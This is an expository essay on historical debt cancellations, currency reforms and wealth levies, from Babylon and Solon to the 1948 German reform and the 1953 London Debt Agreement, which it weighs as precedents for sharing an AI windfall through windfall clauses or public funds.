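# Debt Cancellations, Currency Reforms and Wealth Levies as Precedents for Sharing an AI Windfall

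## What a reset is and why it is compared with an AI windfall

In June 1948 the American, British and French military governments in western Germany replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark. Wages, prices and rents carried over at one to one, but savings converted at a much lower rate. Under the laws, which Tribe (2001) examines clause by clause in *The 1948 Currency Reform*, a person with 100 Reichsmarks in the bank had about 6.50 Deutsche Marks by October, while someone who owned a house or a factory still owned all of it.

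The reform left physical property unchanged that weekend, but it made many people much poorer than their neighbours by changing what they could claim. An entitlement is a claim to property, income or repayment that a legal order recognises and will enforce, such as a house deed or a savings account, which is a claim on a bank. A reset, also called a clean slate, is a deliberate, economy-wide change to existing entitlements, made at one date or by one law. This definition excludes an ordinary bankruptcy, which affects a single debtor, and inflation, though inflation can ruin savers just as thoroughly. Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, a study of the wealth levy that France introduced in 1945, points out that inflation also shifts wealth between people but that no government has to endorse it openly. Officials have to approve a reset openly, so the people who lose from it know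 whom to blame.

The military governors of 1948 saw that their currency reform hit people who held money and spared those who held goods or property. Their law gave German legislators until the end of that year to equalise the burdens (*Extracts from the British Military Government Law No. 61*, 1948, in German History in Documents and Images). The legislators took until August 1952 to pass the Lastenausgleich ("equalisation of burdens"), a levy on surviving property to compensate people who had lost theirs in the war. The claimants, whom the historian Michael Hughes calls the war-damaged, made up well over a third of West Germans and included bombed-out families, expellees from eastern Europe and savers whom the currency reform had wiped out. The rate was 50 per cent, payable over thirty years, on wealth as it stood on 21 June 1948 (O'Donovan, *One-off wealth taxes*, 2021). That day was the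 levy's reference date, the date on which a reset measures people's holdings, debts or residence, so property that an owner sold or gave away in 1950 still counted.

### Four instruments

Governments have four main ways to carry out a reset. They differ in who bears the cost and in how much officials have to find out before they start.

Cancelling a debt needs the least preparation. The lender takes the loss and the borrower gains, and a ruler who cancels all debts needs no valuation, only courts that refuse to collect. A ruler who wants to free farmers but not merchants has to know which debts are which. The economic case for cancellation usually rests on debt overhang, a debt so large that the borrower has little reason to invest because the gain would go to creditors. For example, a farmer has little reason to dig an irrigation ditch if a moneylender would take the extra harvest. The argument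 against cancellation is moral hazard, meaning that borrowers take more risks or repay less reliably because they expect relief. Lenders may also expect further cancellations and charge more for the next loan or refuse it.

A currency reform replaces one currency with another at set rates, which often differ for cash, deposits, debts and wages. *Monetary Overhang and Reforms in the 1940s* (Dornbusch and Wolf, 1990) describes the price controls, shortages and black markets that most European governments faced after 1945, when people had far more money than there were goods to buy with it. Most of those governments froze liquid assets, and many wrote off deposits outright. Holders of cash and deposits lose in such a reform, while owners of goods and buildings gain by comparison, as do debtors when their debts are reduced along with the money. The state has to collect the old notes, but the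 reform is otherwise easy to administer because banks already have records of who holds deposits.

A capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth held at a fixed date and often payable in instalments, demands much more of officials, because every farm, workshop and block of shares above the exempt amount has to be valued. France's 1945 levy drew about 2.4 million returns from 15 per cent of taxpaying households. People at the time spoke of a "fiscal death" because the tax office used the same valuation rules it applied to estates. Property owners pay the levy, and who gains depends on how the government uses the money. A 1959 survey by Robson, which Brassac summarises, sorted the levies that followed the Second World War on that basis. Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark mainly wanted to hold down inflation, Finland and West Germany to compensate people for losses, and France and Italy to fund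 ordinary government spending.

The last instrument transfers the property itself, usually land or company shares, to tenants, workers, citizens at large or the state. The old owners bear the loss unless the state compensates them in full, in which case the transfer is closer to a forced purchase than to a reset. If the state pays no compensation, officials can skip the valuation, but they still need control of the land or share register and enough force to enforce the new entries. Land stays where it is, but a company may be able to move its headquarters.

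These categories overlap. Brassac counts Henry VIII's seizure of the English monasteries from 1536 and the French revolutionaries' seizure of Church property after 1789 among the most important capital levies in history, though both could be classed as land transfers. Governments also use several instruments at once. When the Soviet zone of Germany introduced its own currency reform, officials declared that large landowners and company bosses had already lost their property and announced audits of old accounts above 3,000 Reichsmarks to remove war profits, according to a document in German History in Documents and Images.

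### The windfall and the clause

A transformative windfall means gains from advanced AI large enough to change how a country's or the world's income is divided. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect broad automation to speed up growth and lower labour's share of income. Most of the gains may then go to a small group of people and firms, and they think that without redistribution, inequality may exceed any level seen in the industrial economy.

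One proposed response is the windfall clause, an AI company's advance commitment to give away a set share of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that companies sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. A longer report under the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests annual profits of 1 per cent of world output as a rough threshold. Other proposals would give the public a stake in the companies, often through a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets such as company shares for citizens and may pay them dividends. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half ownership of the leading AI companies, a plan that Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, attacks as a recipe for disaster. OpenAI, the company behind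 ChatGPT, has reportedly offered between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares to start such a fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals of this kind by how much control over capital they give citizens. AGI here means AI able to do essentially all human work. Cash payments give citizens little control. A state fund gives them more, because the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the company moves, and shares in citizens' own names give them even more. The historical instruments differ in the same way, since a levy paid out as compensation gives people money while a land reform gives them the land.

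In their 2020 report, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a company which refuses to sign the clause and then earns a windfall should not count on business as usual, because concentrated wealth and mass unemployment could create "immense political pressure to tax or expropriate windfall-generating assets". On that view the clause is a kind of insurance against a reset, and past resets are the best available description of what a company would be insuring against. The report's own precedents are corporate giving, national oil funds and billionaires' pledges, but one of them involved fear of a reset. In 1946 Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, was worried about criticism and nationalisation and offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not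 want to draw attention to how much the company had earned.

The essay *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, in Noema, also favours acting early, arguing that political resistance inevitably undermines large-scale redistribution once wealth has concentrated. Its examples, such as the 1944 American law that gave veterans education and loans, created new entitlements without cancelling old ones. "Inevitably" seems too strong, because the Lastenausgleich redistributed wealth on a large scale from people who already owned the property, and it became law.

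Most resets divided losses or old claims after a shock, whereas a windfall clause divides gains that do not yet exist. This weakens the comparison whichever cases are chosen. By 1948 there were not enough goods for all the Reichsmarks to buy, so some people had to end up poorer, and the currency reform decided who. O'Donovan stresses how large a part chance had played in which families lost property to bombing, which made it easier to ask those who had been spared to pay. Signing a windfall clause takes no property from anyone that day, and a company can sign at little expected cost because the payout is improbable.

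The difference between sharing a future windfall and taking existing property probably shrinks as the profits get closer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to sign a windfall clause once a windfall is clearly coming. By the time the profits arrive, shareholders will think of them as theirs, and a payment under the clause may feel much like a levy. Investors who buy shares in AI companies at 2026 prices have arguably already paid for part of the windfall. A compulsory half-share of those companies is therefore much closer to the historical transfers of property than a voluntary clause is.

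Three questions from the old cases seem to apply to the new proposals. The first is whether a reset will have legitimacy, meaning that those who lose as well as those who gain accept that it was rightly made and should stand. The second is whether it will cause capital flight, the movement of wealth or its owners out of reach before or after a measure that would take part of it. The third is whether it will provoke backlash, organised action by those who lose from a reset, or fear they will, to block, reverse or forbid it. The credibility problem underlies all three. It is the difficulty of making people believe that a one-off measure will not be repeated, or that a promise will be kept. A government that levies wealth has to convince owners that it will not come back for more, while a company that signs a windfall clause has to convince everyone else that it will eventually pay.

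### How far the cases can be trusted

O'Donovan wanted to give policymakers better evidence on one-off wealth taxes but decided against statistical methods because there have been few such taxes, the circumstances were too unusual for easy comparison, and the economic data are often poor. Even the sums raised are uncertain. Robson's estimates, which O'Donovan reproduces, put the yield of the French levy at 4.7 per cent of a year's national income and that of the West German levy at 71.4 per cent. Brassac estimates that French tax bills came to about 12 per cent of national income but payments to only about 3.2 per cent, because inflation of around 50 per cent a year reduced the real value of the instalments. He puts the West German bills at roughly 60 per cent.

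Levies have also typically come with wars, high inflation or the founding of new states, so the precedents come from periods when conditions made a levy easier to carry out. Under the 1948 law, for instance, Germans needed permission even to take on a debt in foreign currency, so capital had few legal ways out. A government that tried to copy the Lastenausgleich during an AI boom would lack such conditions, since it would have open capital markets and no wartime destruction to justify the tax.

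The German currency reform was also bundled with other policies. Income tax cuts of about a third and the first steps in lifting price controls followed within days. Shops filled overnight, and the new currency is popularly remembered as the cause. *When the Deutsch Mark was in short supply* (Grünbacher 2017) attributes the full shops to traders releasing goods they had hoarded in anticipation. Prices then rose while wages stayed fixed, the unions called a one-day general strike in November 1948, and unemployment went from 3.2 per cent in the second quarter of 1948 to 12.2 per cent in February 1950. Grünbacher dates the boom to 1952 or 1953 and credits exports for it. Tribe lists other explanations offered by critics of the standard story, including American aid, plentiful labour, recovery elsewhere in Europe and the Korean War. One country's history cannot show how much the reset contributed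 to the boom.

The choice of cases changed the verdict on capital levies. In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, Eichengreen (1989) argued that property owners in a democracy are sure to delay a levy, that delay lets capital escape, and that levies succeed only in cases like occupied Japan, where an outside power imposed the tax. The economist Michael Keen relied on that survey in an IMF post (2013), written when governments were deep in debt after the financial crisis. He wrote that levies had rarely raised much revenue and that Eichengreen had found only one success. Brassac reads Eichengreen as having found two, the second a marginal success in Czechoslovakia after the First World War. More importantly, O'Donovan shows that the survey covered almost nothing after 1945 apart from Japan. It left out the Lastenausgleich, which raised more relative to national income than any other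 levy in Robson's table.

In newer work, O'Donovan also selects cases, closely examining one levy chosen as a relative success and another chosen as a relative failure, and warns that lessons from the 1940s may be of limited use to governments in very different circumstances. A close case history can trace how a measure succeeded or failed and show that something is possible. An elected West German parliament voted for a 50 per cent levy on property that raised a great deal, so Eichengreen's rule cannot hold as stated. But this case doesn't show how often other parliaments would do the same, and this parliament was completing a task that occupying generals had set.

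## Debt cancellation by royal or religious law, and how lenders adapted

King Ammi-saduqa of Babylon cancelled debts across his kingdom at the start of his reign, in 1646 BC on the chronology most historians use. His edict is the best preserved of its kind. Arkhipov (2017), in *Старовавилонские «указы о справедливости»* ("Old Babylonian 'Edicts of Justice'"), translated it from two clay tablets and explained it section by section. Earlier kings had issued similar edicts, and fragments of two survive. The Babylonians called such a measure *mīšarum*, usually translated as "justice" or "equity", though Arkhipov thinks the word meant something closer to the right and undistorted order of things.

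The main clause cancelled loans of grain or silver made at interest to "an Akkadian or an Amorite", the two peoples of the kingdom. Westbrook's English version (2005, in *Law in the Ancient World*) says of the lender that "because the king has established justice for the land, his tablet is broken", so he could no longer collect on it. Arkhipov infers from the mention of the two peoples that foreigners still had to pay their debts. The king also wrote off what herdsmen, farming contractors and merchants' associations owed the palace. For the merchants, this covered debts going back to the previous cancellation, seventeen years earlier. Tavern keepers could no longer collect for beer and grain they had given on credit. People from seven named places who had sold or pledged themselves, their wives or their children for debt went free, but anyone born a slave stayed with the new owner.

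### Trade loans and the lenders who faked them

Merchants got no such relief. A man who had taken silver, barley or goods to buy stock, equip a caravan or join a partnership still had to repay on the agreed terms, and the king cancelled only the extra interest that some lenders charged for late payment. Arkhipov explains that poor families borrowed as a last resort, often pledging a house, their only field or a child, whereas merchants used credit as a normal part of business. Cancelling merchants' debts would not have helped the people the king was trying to help. Observatory's *Debt Forgiveness in the Bronze Age* adds that investors in long-distance trade already shared the risk. If robbers took the caravan or the ship sank through no fault of the merchant, the debt lapsed without a royal order. The line between exempt and cancelled loans may have been unclear in practice. According to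 *qīptum Loans According to a Legal Document from Old Babylonian period*, the government cancelled dealings in one type of commercial loan that scholars had thought the edict exempted.

Exempting trade gave moneylenders a reason to describe their loans as trade. Some had borrowers sign for goods "for purchases" or "for safekeeping" and took interest anyway. Under the edict, the document was void if the borrower brought witnesses who proved that the lender had taken interest. A lender who withheld the tablet and swore that an ordinary loan had been an investment owed six times the sum, and was put to death if he could not pay. A lender who kept pressing for a void debt also faced the death penalty.

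The king also had to deal with early collection. Every Babylonian king seems to have proclaimed a cancellation on taking the throne, so lenders expected one when the old king died. Ammi-saduqa ordered creditors, again on pain of death, to refund whatever they had collected since a day about one month before the edict. Arkhipov thinks this was the day the previous king died. In the terms of later resets, it was a backdated reference date. Without it, lenders could have used the month of mourning to collect debts before the king cancelled them.

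### Whether kings enforced the edicts, and how often they issued them

Mesopotamian kings boasted of their justice, so historians have reason to ask whether their debt edicts were obeyed. The edicts' growing detail, which an essay carried by China Rising (2023) treats as proof that they were, is weak evidence because scribes copied old clauses into each new edict whether or not they still applied. For example, Ammi-saduqa's edict freed the debt slaves of seven places that had probably all left Babylonian control by his time.

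Letters show that people invoked royal debt decrees in actual disputes. Veenhof (2020), in *Law and Trade in Ancient Mesopotamia and Anatolia*, describes a man who borrowed a few shekels at 20 per cent under an earlier king, Samsu-iluna, and handed over his field as security. The creditor took the whole harvest. Someone with influence then wrote to tell the creditor to return the barley, because the king's decree required anyone who had collected a debt to pay it back. Hammurabi's laws had a rule for almost exactly this case, under which the debtor would have kept whatever was left of the harvest after repaying the loan, the interest and the costs of cultivation, but the letter writer relied on the decree instead. Veenhof found that people regularly appealed to royal decrees in letters, while no letter and none of the hundreds of court records from the period contains an appeal to Hammurabi's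 laws.

Arkhipov adds evidence from the archives. Lenders broke a debt tablet once the borrower had repaid, so most of the tablets that archaeologists find record unpaid debts. A very large share of them date from the years of cancellations, apparently because lenders left the worthless tablets in storage. Letters also mention Tutu-nasir, who fled from his creditor to another town and came home to Sippar as soon as the king had cancelled the debts.

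Some kings also ordered buyers to return land. Moore (2020), in *Redemption in the Old Babylonian Period*, identifies one tablet as such an order by Rim-Sin, king of the southern city of Larsa, though its first editor had classed it as a school exercise. Buyers had to give back any house, orchard, riverside field or temple office they had bought. A buyer who had built a house on a ruined plot could keep it but had to provide another ruined plot in exchange. Courts applied such orders narrowly. Sellers had to sue, which could take six years, and lost if they still owned other land. Buyers who paid compensation instead of returning the property usually paid only a third or a quarter of the original price. Arkhipov infers that the courts were guaranteeing families a minimum to live on, not trying to undo every sale.

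The regularity of these cancellations is more disputed. *The Delphic Oracle Was Their Davos* (Siman 2019), an interview with Michael Hudson, the economist who brought the edicts to a wide public, sums up his finding as cancellations "on a more or less regular basis". The known dates support this only loosely. Rim-Sin issued edicts in years 1, 25, 41 and 49 of his reign, Hammurabi in years 1, 12 and 32, and Samsu-iluna in years 1, 8, 17 and 28. The gaps run from seven years to twenty-four. Subjects could be sure of one cancellation per king, but Arkhipov, following the historian Dominique Charpin, thinks the later ones came when a king annexed territory or faced a crisis, and he calls their timing unpredictable.

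In *Modern (Mis)interpretations of Clean Slates*, Hudson criticises specialists who doubted that such edicts worked. Samuel Kramer read early Sumerian measures of this kind as tax cuts that were too little, too late. Stephen Lieberman argued that kings would not have had to keep repeating the edicts if they had worked. Hudson replies that the kings never meant to abolish debt. He argues that they let lending resume each time and cancelled debts again once farmers could no longer pay, because a farmer in bondage to a moneylender could not serve in the army or labour on royal works. Both views can be true, since the edicts relieved people already in debt but did nothing about why they had borrowed, and kings probably knew this. Relief also served the kings' own interests because, as Veenhof notes, many of the claims the palace wrote off were uncollectable anyway.

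Hudson is less convincing on how lenders responded. He rejects the idea that cancellations made credit riskier and more expensive, partly because no ancient writer is known to have linked interest rates to risk. But in a letter that Arkhipov translates, probably from Rim-Sin's reign, a creditor worries about this risk. He tells his debtor that the king will soon annul the debt tablets and that the debtor will keep the silver he owes. The debtor swore to pay within five days.

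Lenders could also have raised interest rates to cover the risk of cancellation, but the increase would have been large. A lender who wants 20 per cent and sees a one in ten chance of cancellation has to charge 33⅓ per cent, because nine loans in ten must then bring in what ten would have. Lawgivers set standard rates, 20 per cent on silver and a third on barley, so lenders could not openly charge more. This left them with early collection, disguised loans and waivers. A debt note from Kanesh, an Assyrian trading settlement in Anatolia, has a clause requiring the borrower to return the grain even if the ruler cancels debts. Similar clauses appear in two Syrian kingdoms but not in Babylonia or Larsa. Arkhipov suspects that kings there banned them, and the edicts would have been useless if every lender had insisted on such a clause.

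### The Jubilee and the seventh year

The Hebrew Bible has the closest parallel to the Babylonian edicts, and its word for the Jubilee release, *derôr*, is related to a Babylonian term for such a release. Under Leviticus 25, the release came every fiftieth year, the Jubilee, regardless of who was king. Land that a family had sold returned to it, and Israelites who had sold themselves into service went home.

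In Leviticus, God instructs buyers and sellers to price land by the number of harvests left before the next Jubilee. If a field yields 10 a year, a buyer pays 300 with thirty years left and 50 with five. A seller who buys the field back early pays for the harvests that remain, so a field sold for 300 costs 200 to redeem after ten years. A modern buyer would also discount distant harvests. At 10 per cent a year, thirty harvests would be worth about 94 and five about 38, so the price would still fall as the Jubilee approached.

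So the Jubilee cost an informed buyer nothing, because he had paid only to use the field for a number of years, and the return of the land ended what was really a lease. The family received less at the start, because a lease sells for less than outright ownership. In exchange, a farmer in trouble could not permanently sell the land his grandchildren would inherit. Here too, there was an exemption, for houses in walled towns. Such a house became the buyer's for good if the seller did not redeem it within a year, so town property could change hands much as it does today.

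In Deuteronomy 15, Moses tells every creditor to release what a fellow Israelite owes him every seventh year, though he may still press a foreigner. Some scholars read this as a one-year pause in collection, but later Jewish law treated it as cancellation. Israelites could not charge each other interest, so a lender could not charge more to cover the risk of cancellation. If he lent 100 late in the sixth year and the debt was still unpaid at the release, he lost the 100 and had no interest from his other loans to Israelites to make up for it. The sensible course was to stop lending as the seventh year approached, but Moses calls it a wicked thought to refuse a poor neighbour for that reason.

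Moral appeals did not stop people from refusing to lend. According to the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about AD 200, the sage Hillel responded in the late first century BC by introducing the *prosbul*, a creditor's declaration before judges that he could collect his debts whenever he wished. Arkhipov explains that it relied on a legal fiction. The release covered only debts between private people, so lenders recast theirs as debts to the community. The borrower had to own some land, but the rabbis allowed the lender to grant him a small piece of the lender's own field. Credit became available again, but poor borrowers lost the protection that the release was meant to give them.

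The prosbul is also evidence that people took the seventh-year release seriously, since lenders would not have needed a way around a law that was ignored. A debt note from the Judean desert, dated to the second year of the emperor Nero, supports this, because the borrower promises to repay even in a sabbatical year. The practice of leaving fields fallow every seventh year is also fairly well attested, and 1 Maccabees blames it for the hunger of a besieged Jewish garrison in the second century BC.

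There is no comparable evidence for the Jubilee. No biblical narrative describes one taking place, and the rabbis held that it had lapsed when the Assyrians deported the tribes east of the Jordan. The Bible does record single releases by people in power, which look more like the Babylonian edicts. With a Babylonian army outside Jerusalem around 588 BC, King Zedekiah had slave owners free their Hebrew slaves, a release for which the Book of Jeremiah again uses the word *derôr*. When the besiegers withdrew for a while, the owners took the slaves back. Some scholars have argued that Mesopotamian and biblical practice confirm each other, but *Andurārum and Mišarum* (Lemche 1979) observed that their case rested partly on the biblical institutions themselves, which makes it weak evidence that Israelites kept the Jubilee. The Jubilee may have been an ideal that nobody ever carried out, in which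 case its price rule shows only how the people who wrote it expected buyers to behave.

### Solon and his friends

In 594 BC, by the traditional dating, the Athenians gave Solon power to settle a conflict between rich and poor. He cancelled debts, a measure known as the *seisachtheia* ("shaking off of burdens"), and banned loans secured on the borrower's person. Many of the poor also wanted him to divide up the land, but he refused.

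Two ancient accounts describe how insiders profited from Solon's debt cancellation. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, which comes from Aristotle's school, Solon told some leading citizens about the plan beforehand, and they grew rich by borrowing money to buy a great deal of land. Plutarch, writing more than four centuries later, names three of them, Conon, Cleinias and Hipponicus, and adds that Solon had told them he would leave land alone. That assurance mattered as much as news of the cancellation, because a man who borrowed 100 to buy a field worth 100 would gain 100, at the lender's expense, only if the debt was cancelled and he kept the field. Traders who hoarded goods before the German currency reform of 1948 were making a similar bet.

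Solon's enemies said he had been part of his friends' scheme to borrow money and buy land just before he cancelled debts. Aristotle's school thought this implausible, because a man who had turned down the chance to become tyrant would hardly have taken part in something so petty. Plutarch reports that Solon cleared his name when it came out that he had lent five talents, a fortune, and had been the first to give up his claim. The story about the friends may also be an invention. The three men named belonged to some of the wealthiest families of later Athens, and a rumour that their money came from a swindle would have suited their political opponents. Plutarch also cites Androtion, who thought Solon had only lowered interest and changed the coinage. Even so, Athenians found the story believable enough to repeat for centuries, and the same scheme would work under any government that cancels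 debts but leaves property alone.

Ammi-saduqa's backdated refund order targeted creditors who had collected before the cancellation, so it would not have stopped Solon's friends, who borrowed knowing that a cancellation was coming. Stopping them would have required a different rule, such as excluding recent loans from the cancellation.

### The Japanese decree of 1297

In the late thirteenth century, the direct vassals of the Kamakura shogunate, Japan's military government, fought off two Mongol invasions. These defensive wars left no conquered land to reward them with, and by 1297 many had sold or pawned their estates. That year the shogunate ordered buyers to return the land without payment. A buyer who was himself a vassal could keep land he had held for twenty years, but moneylenders and other commoners had to return it however long they had held it. The shogunate also banned vassals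 from selling or pawning land and closed its courts to lawsuits over money debts. It did not interfere with pawnbrokers who lent against goods kept in their storehouses. People called such decrees *tokusei*, "virtuous government".

Vassals got their land back and then found it hard to borrow. The next year the shogunate reversed much of the decree, allowing sales and pawning again and reopening the courts to creditors, though the vassals kept the land they had recovered. The episode is consistent with the idea that lenders withdraw when they expect another cancellation. But lenders also could not have enforced new loans to vassals while the courts were closed to them, and the episode does not show how much each factor contributed.

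Buyers and lenders then rewrote their contracts. In many later deeds of sale, the seller promised to make no claim on the land even if a *tokusei* decree came. These clauses spread well beyond the shogun's vassals, which suggests that ordinary buyers thought another cancellation was a real possibility. Some people recorded a sale as a gift to a temple, for much the same reason that Babylonian lenders had recorded loans as purchases.

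In fifteenth-century Japan, crowds of peasants and carters demanded *tokusei* (debt cancellation), attacking moneylenders' storehouses and burning the deeds. The Ashikaga shogunate began to make money from the demand. From 1454 a debtor could have his debt cancelled by paying the government a tenth of it, and soon afterwards creditors could pay a fee to keep their claims.

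## Modern debt write-downs and what followed

Economists have tried to measure the effects of modern debt write-downs, whereas nobody in Babylon or Kamakura measured whether farmers grew more after a ruler cancelled their debts. Much of the modern work tests the idea that debt overhang discourages investment. If the idea is right, a lender can sometimes recover more by forgiving part of a debt than by demanding full repayment.

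### How a lender can gain by forgiving

Suppose a workshop owes a bank 100 but will be worth only 60 when the loan falls due. The owner could spend 10 of her own money on repairs that would raise its value to 90. She has no reason to, because the bank would take the whole 90. So the bank gets 60. If it cuts the debt to 75, she makes the repairs, pays the 75 and keeps 15, which leaves her 5 better off after the cost of the repairs. The bank recovers 15 more than it would have by holding out for 100.

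Cutting the debt to any amount between 60 and 80 leaves both the owner and the bank better off. A cut to 85 achieves nothing, because the owner would spend 10 to keep 5. Giving the owner ten more years to repay the 100 with interest would achieve nothing either, because the bank would still take the whole gain. The argument fails for a borrower who can pay. If the workshop were going to be worth 150 anyway, the bank would lose whatever it forgave.

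A further problem arises when there are many lenders. If ten banks are owed 10 each and nine of them cut their claims to 7.5, the total falls to 77.5, the owner makes the repairs, and the tenth bank collects its full 10, so every bank would prefer to be the one that holds out. If three hold out, the debt stays at 82.5, the repairs aren't worth making and all ten banks lose. This is the economic case for a reset by law, since a law can bind all the lenders at once.

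### The American gold clauses

After the inflation that followed the Civil War, American lenders wrote a gold clause into nearly every long-term contract, which let them demand repayment in gold or in enough dollars to buy the gold the loan was originally worth. In 1933 President Roosevelt began to let the dollar fall, and the official price of an ounce of gold eventually rose from $20.67 to $35. Under the clauses, borrowers would have owed $1.69 for every dollar of face value. Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* estimates that about $100 billion of long-term bonds had gold clauses, so creditors could have claimed an extra $69 billion from an economy that produced about $60 billion a year.

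Congress voided gold clauses in public and private contracts in June 1933. Creditors sued, and for twenty months companies did not know whether their debts would grow by 69 per cent. *Leverage Risk and Investment* (2024) finds that the clauses covered 97 per cent of the bonds outstanding at listed industrial firms. In February 1935 the Supreme Court upheld Congress by five votes to four.

Randall Kroszner, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied how share and bond prices moved when the Court ruled. Shares in companies with debt returned 5 per cent that day, against 3.5 per cent for companies without any. Corporate bonds rose by an average of 0.89 per cent, although their holders had just lost the right to the extra 69 cents on the dollar, and the bonds of low-rated companies rose most. Government bonds with gold clauses fell. Kroszner argues that investors expected fewer bankruptcies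 and better investment decisions at indebted companies, and valued this more than the lost claim. Nobody doubted that the government could pay, so its bondholders gave up the extra money and got nothing in return.

The share prices alone would be weak evidence. Shares in companies without debt also rose sharply, so much of the day's gain was probably relief that the case was over, and risky shares and bonds tend to rise most in any rally. The fall in government gold bonds is harder to explain that way. But all these prices reflect investors' expectations, which may differ from what companies then did. In 1934, while the lawsuits were pending, American investment was 72 per cent below trend and output 36 per cent below. This fits the idea that uncertainty about the clauses held companies back, but the Depression gave them many other reasons not to invest.

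Reinhart and Trebesch (2015), in *Sovereign Debt Relief and its Aftermath*, put the debt relief at 16 to 17 per cent of American GDP, about as much as the United States lost when European governments stopped paying their war debts in 1934. *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* finds that the Treasury could still sell new bonds and that investors were willing to roll over old ones, though the government paid slightly more to borrow without the gold clause.

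Kroszner contrasts this with Argentina, which broke the peso's one-to-one link with the dollar at the end of 2001 and then converted dollar loans and deposits into pesos. Argentina applied different rates to large and small debtors, which he thinks probably caused needless chaos. The United States cancelled all gold clauses in a single step and on the same terms, and its courts otherwise enforced contracts. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

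### The London Debt Agreement

The gold clauses came up again in London in 1952, when Germany's creditors met to settle debts on which the Nazi government had defaulted. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner, had told West Germany's leaders that they could expect no new private credit until they dealt with the old debts, and the Allies had set the same condition for ending the occupation. Twenty creditor governments signed the agreement with West Germany in February 1953.

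Guinnane's *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung: The 1953 London Debt Agreement* (2004) puts Germany's pre-war debts at about 13.5 billion marks, plus 2.6 billion in unpaid interest, and its post-war aid debts at 16.2 billion. The agreement reduced the pre-war part to about 7.5 billion and the post-war part to about 7 billion, a total cut of roughly half.

The true cut was deeper, because the negotiators counted very little back interest. Simple interest at 3 per cent from 1934 would have come to nearly 7.7 billion marks. They also ignored gold clauses on dollar loans, under which Germany would have owed 7.11 marks per dollar instead of 4.20. This cut the affected debts by about 40 per cent, a loss the lenders had written the clauses into their contracts to prevent. The *Agreement on German External Debts* (1953) also put off all claims arising from the Second World War by countries that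 Germany had fought or occupied, including occupation costs, until a final settlement of reparations.

Everyone at the conference accepted that Germany would pay no more than it could afford, and that its trade surplus set the limit. A country earns the foreign money to pay foreign creditors by selling more abroad than it buys. In the 1920s Germany had borrowed abroad to pay reparations, and the negotiators did not want to repeat that. In 1953 interest payments were 567 million marks and the trade surplus was 708 million. Repayment of principal began in 1958, and the yearly bill rose to 765 million. Even solvent German companies had their foreign debts cut, because every mark they sent abroad used up part of the surplus.

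Germany's creditors turned against one another because money paid to one could not go to another. An American senator complained that his government was writing down what taxpayers were owed so that Germany could pay private bondholders. Hermann Abs, the banker who led the German delegation, used this scarcity to his advantage, but Chancellor Konrad Adenauer undercut him by promising large reparations to Israel at the same time. Creditors in London took this as a sign that Germany could pay more than Abs admitted.

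Germany paid easily. By 1968 its trade surplus was 18.4 billion marks, so its yearly debt payments had fallen from about 80% of the surplus to about 4%. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, acknowledges that in hindsight the terms could look unnecessarily generous.

It is harder to say whether the agreement helped cause the boom. In *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2019) compared West German public spending with an estimate of what it would have been without relief, using a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other countries chosen to resemble West Germany before the agreement. Total public spending was higher than the estimate, and social spending per head rose faster than other kinds of public spending. They also argue that the agreement helped Germany build up the dollar reserves it needed to make the Deutsche Mark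 freely convertible, and helped keep inflation stable.

Even the modest claim that relief "likely contributed" to growth needs care. West Germany was paying almost nothing on these debts before 1953, so the agreement started payments as well as reducing the debts. Relief freed money only compared with paying in full, and it isn't obvious that the Allies would ever have forced West Germany to do that. The more plausible benefit is that settling the old debts reopened access to foreign credit. Grünbacher also dates the boom to 1952 or 1953 and credits exports, so less of the growth can be attributed to relief.

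Campaigners for poor countries have often cited the 1953 London Debt Agreement as a precedent, but Guinnane thinks they misread it. The United States wanted a strong ally against the Soviet Union, and the rest of Europe needed the German economy to recover, so Germany could ask for terms that few poor debtors could hope for.

### Cutting the debt or only postponing it

Reinhart and Trebesch studied 48 debt crises in two groups. The first consists mostly of European governments that owed the United States and Britain debts from the First World War and its aftermath. The second consists of middle-income countries, many of them in Latin America, that defaulted on foreign banks and bondholders between 1978 and 2010. Debt relief averaged 21 per cent of GDP in the first group and 16 per cent in the second.

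Comparing countries before and after relief can mislead, because governments and creditors often wait for a recovery before they strike a deal, so growth may have led to the relief. To get around this, Reinhart and Trebesch studied four occasions when many countries got relief at once, whatever their own circumstances. They compared these countries' growth in income per head over the five years before and after relief with growth in countries that had neither defaulted nor received relief.

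| Event | What debtors got | Difference in yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hoover Moratorium, 1931 | A one-year pause in war-debt payments | +2.6 points, but +0.9 and indistinguishable from zero against a wider group |
| War-debt defaults, 1934 | Debts that were in effect written off | +4.7 points (+2.2 against a wider group) |
| Baker plan, 1986 | Longer terms, lower interest and new loans | −1.9 points, indistinguishable from zero |
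| Brady plan, 1990 | Cuts in face value | +3.1 points |

Growth sped up after both write-offs but did not clearly do so after either postponement. This matches the workshop example, in which the owner gained nothing from extra time. After the Brady plan, the debtors' credit ratings also rose by about 7 points on a 100-point scale relative to the comparison countries. The market price of their loans rose after the plan was announced, although everyone knew lenders would take deep losses. American corporate bonds had risen in a similar way in 1935.

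Timing weakens the comparison between cutting and postponing debt. Write-offs came three years after postponement in the 1930s and four years after it in the 1980s, so countries may have been closer to recovery by then, whatever their creditors did. Reinhart and Trebesch allow for events that affected all countries alike, and they found no effect when they tested an earlier, false date for the relief. These checks make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out. Reinhart and Trebesch also note that several governments left the gold standard in the 1930s and could then loosen monetary policy, which would have helped growth even without a default.

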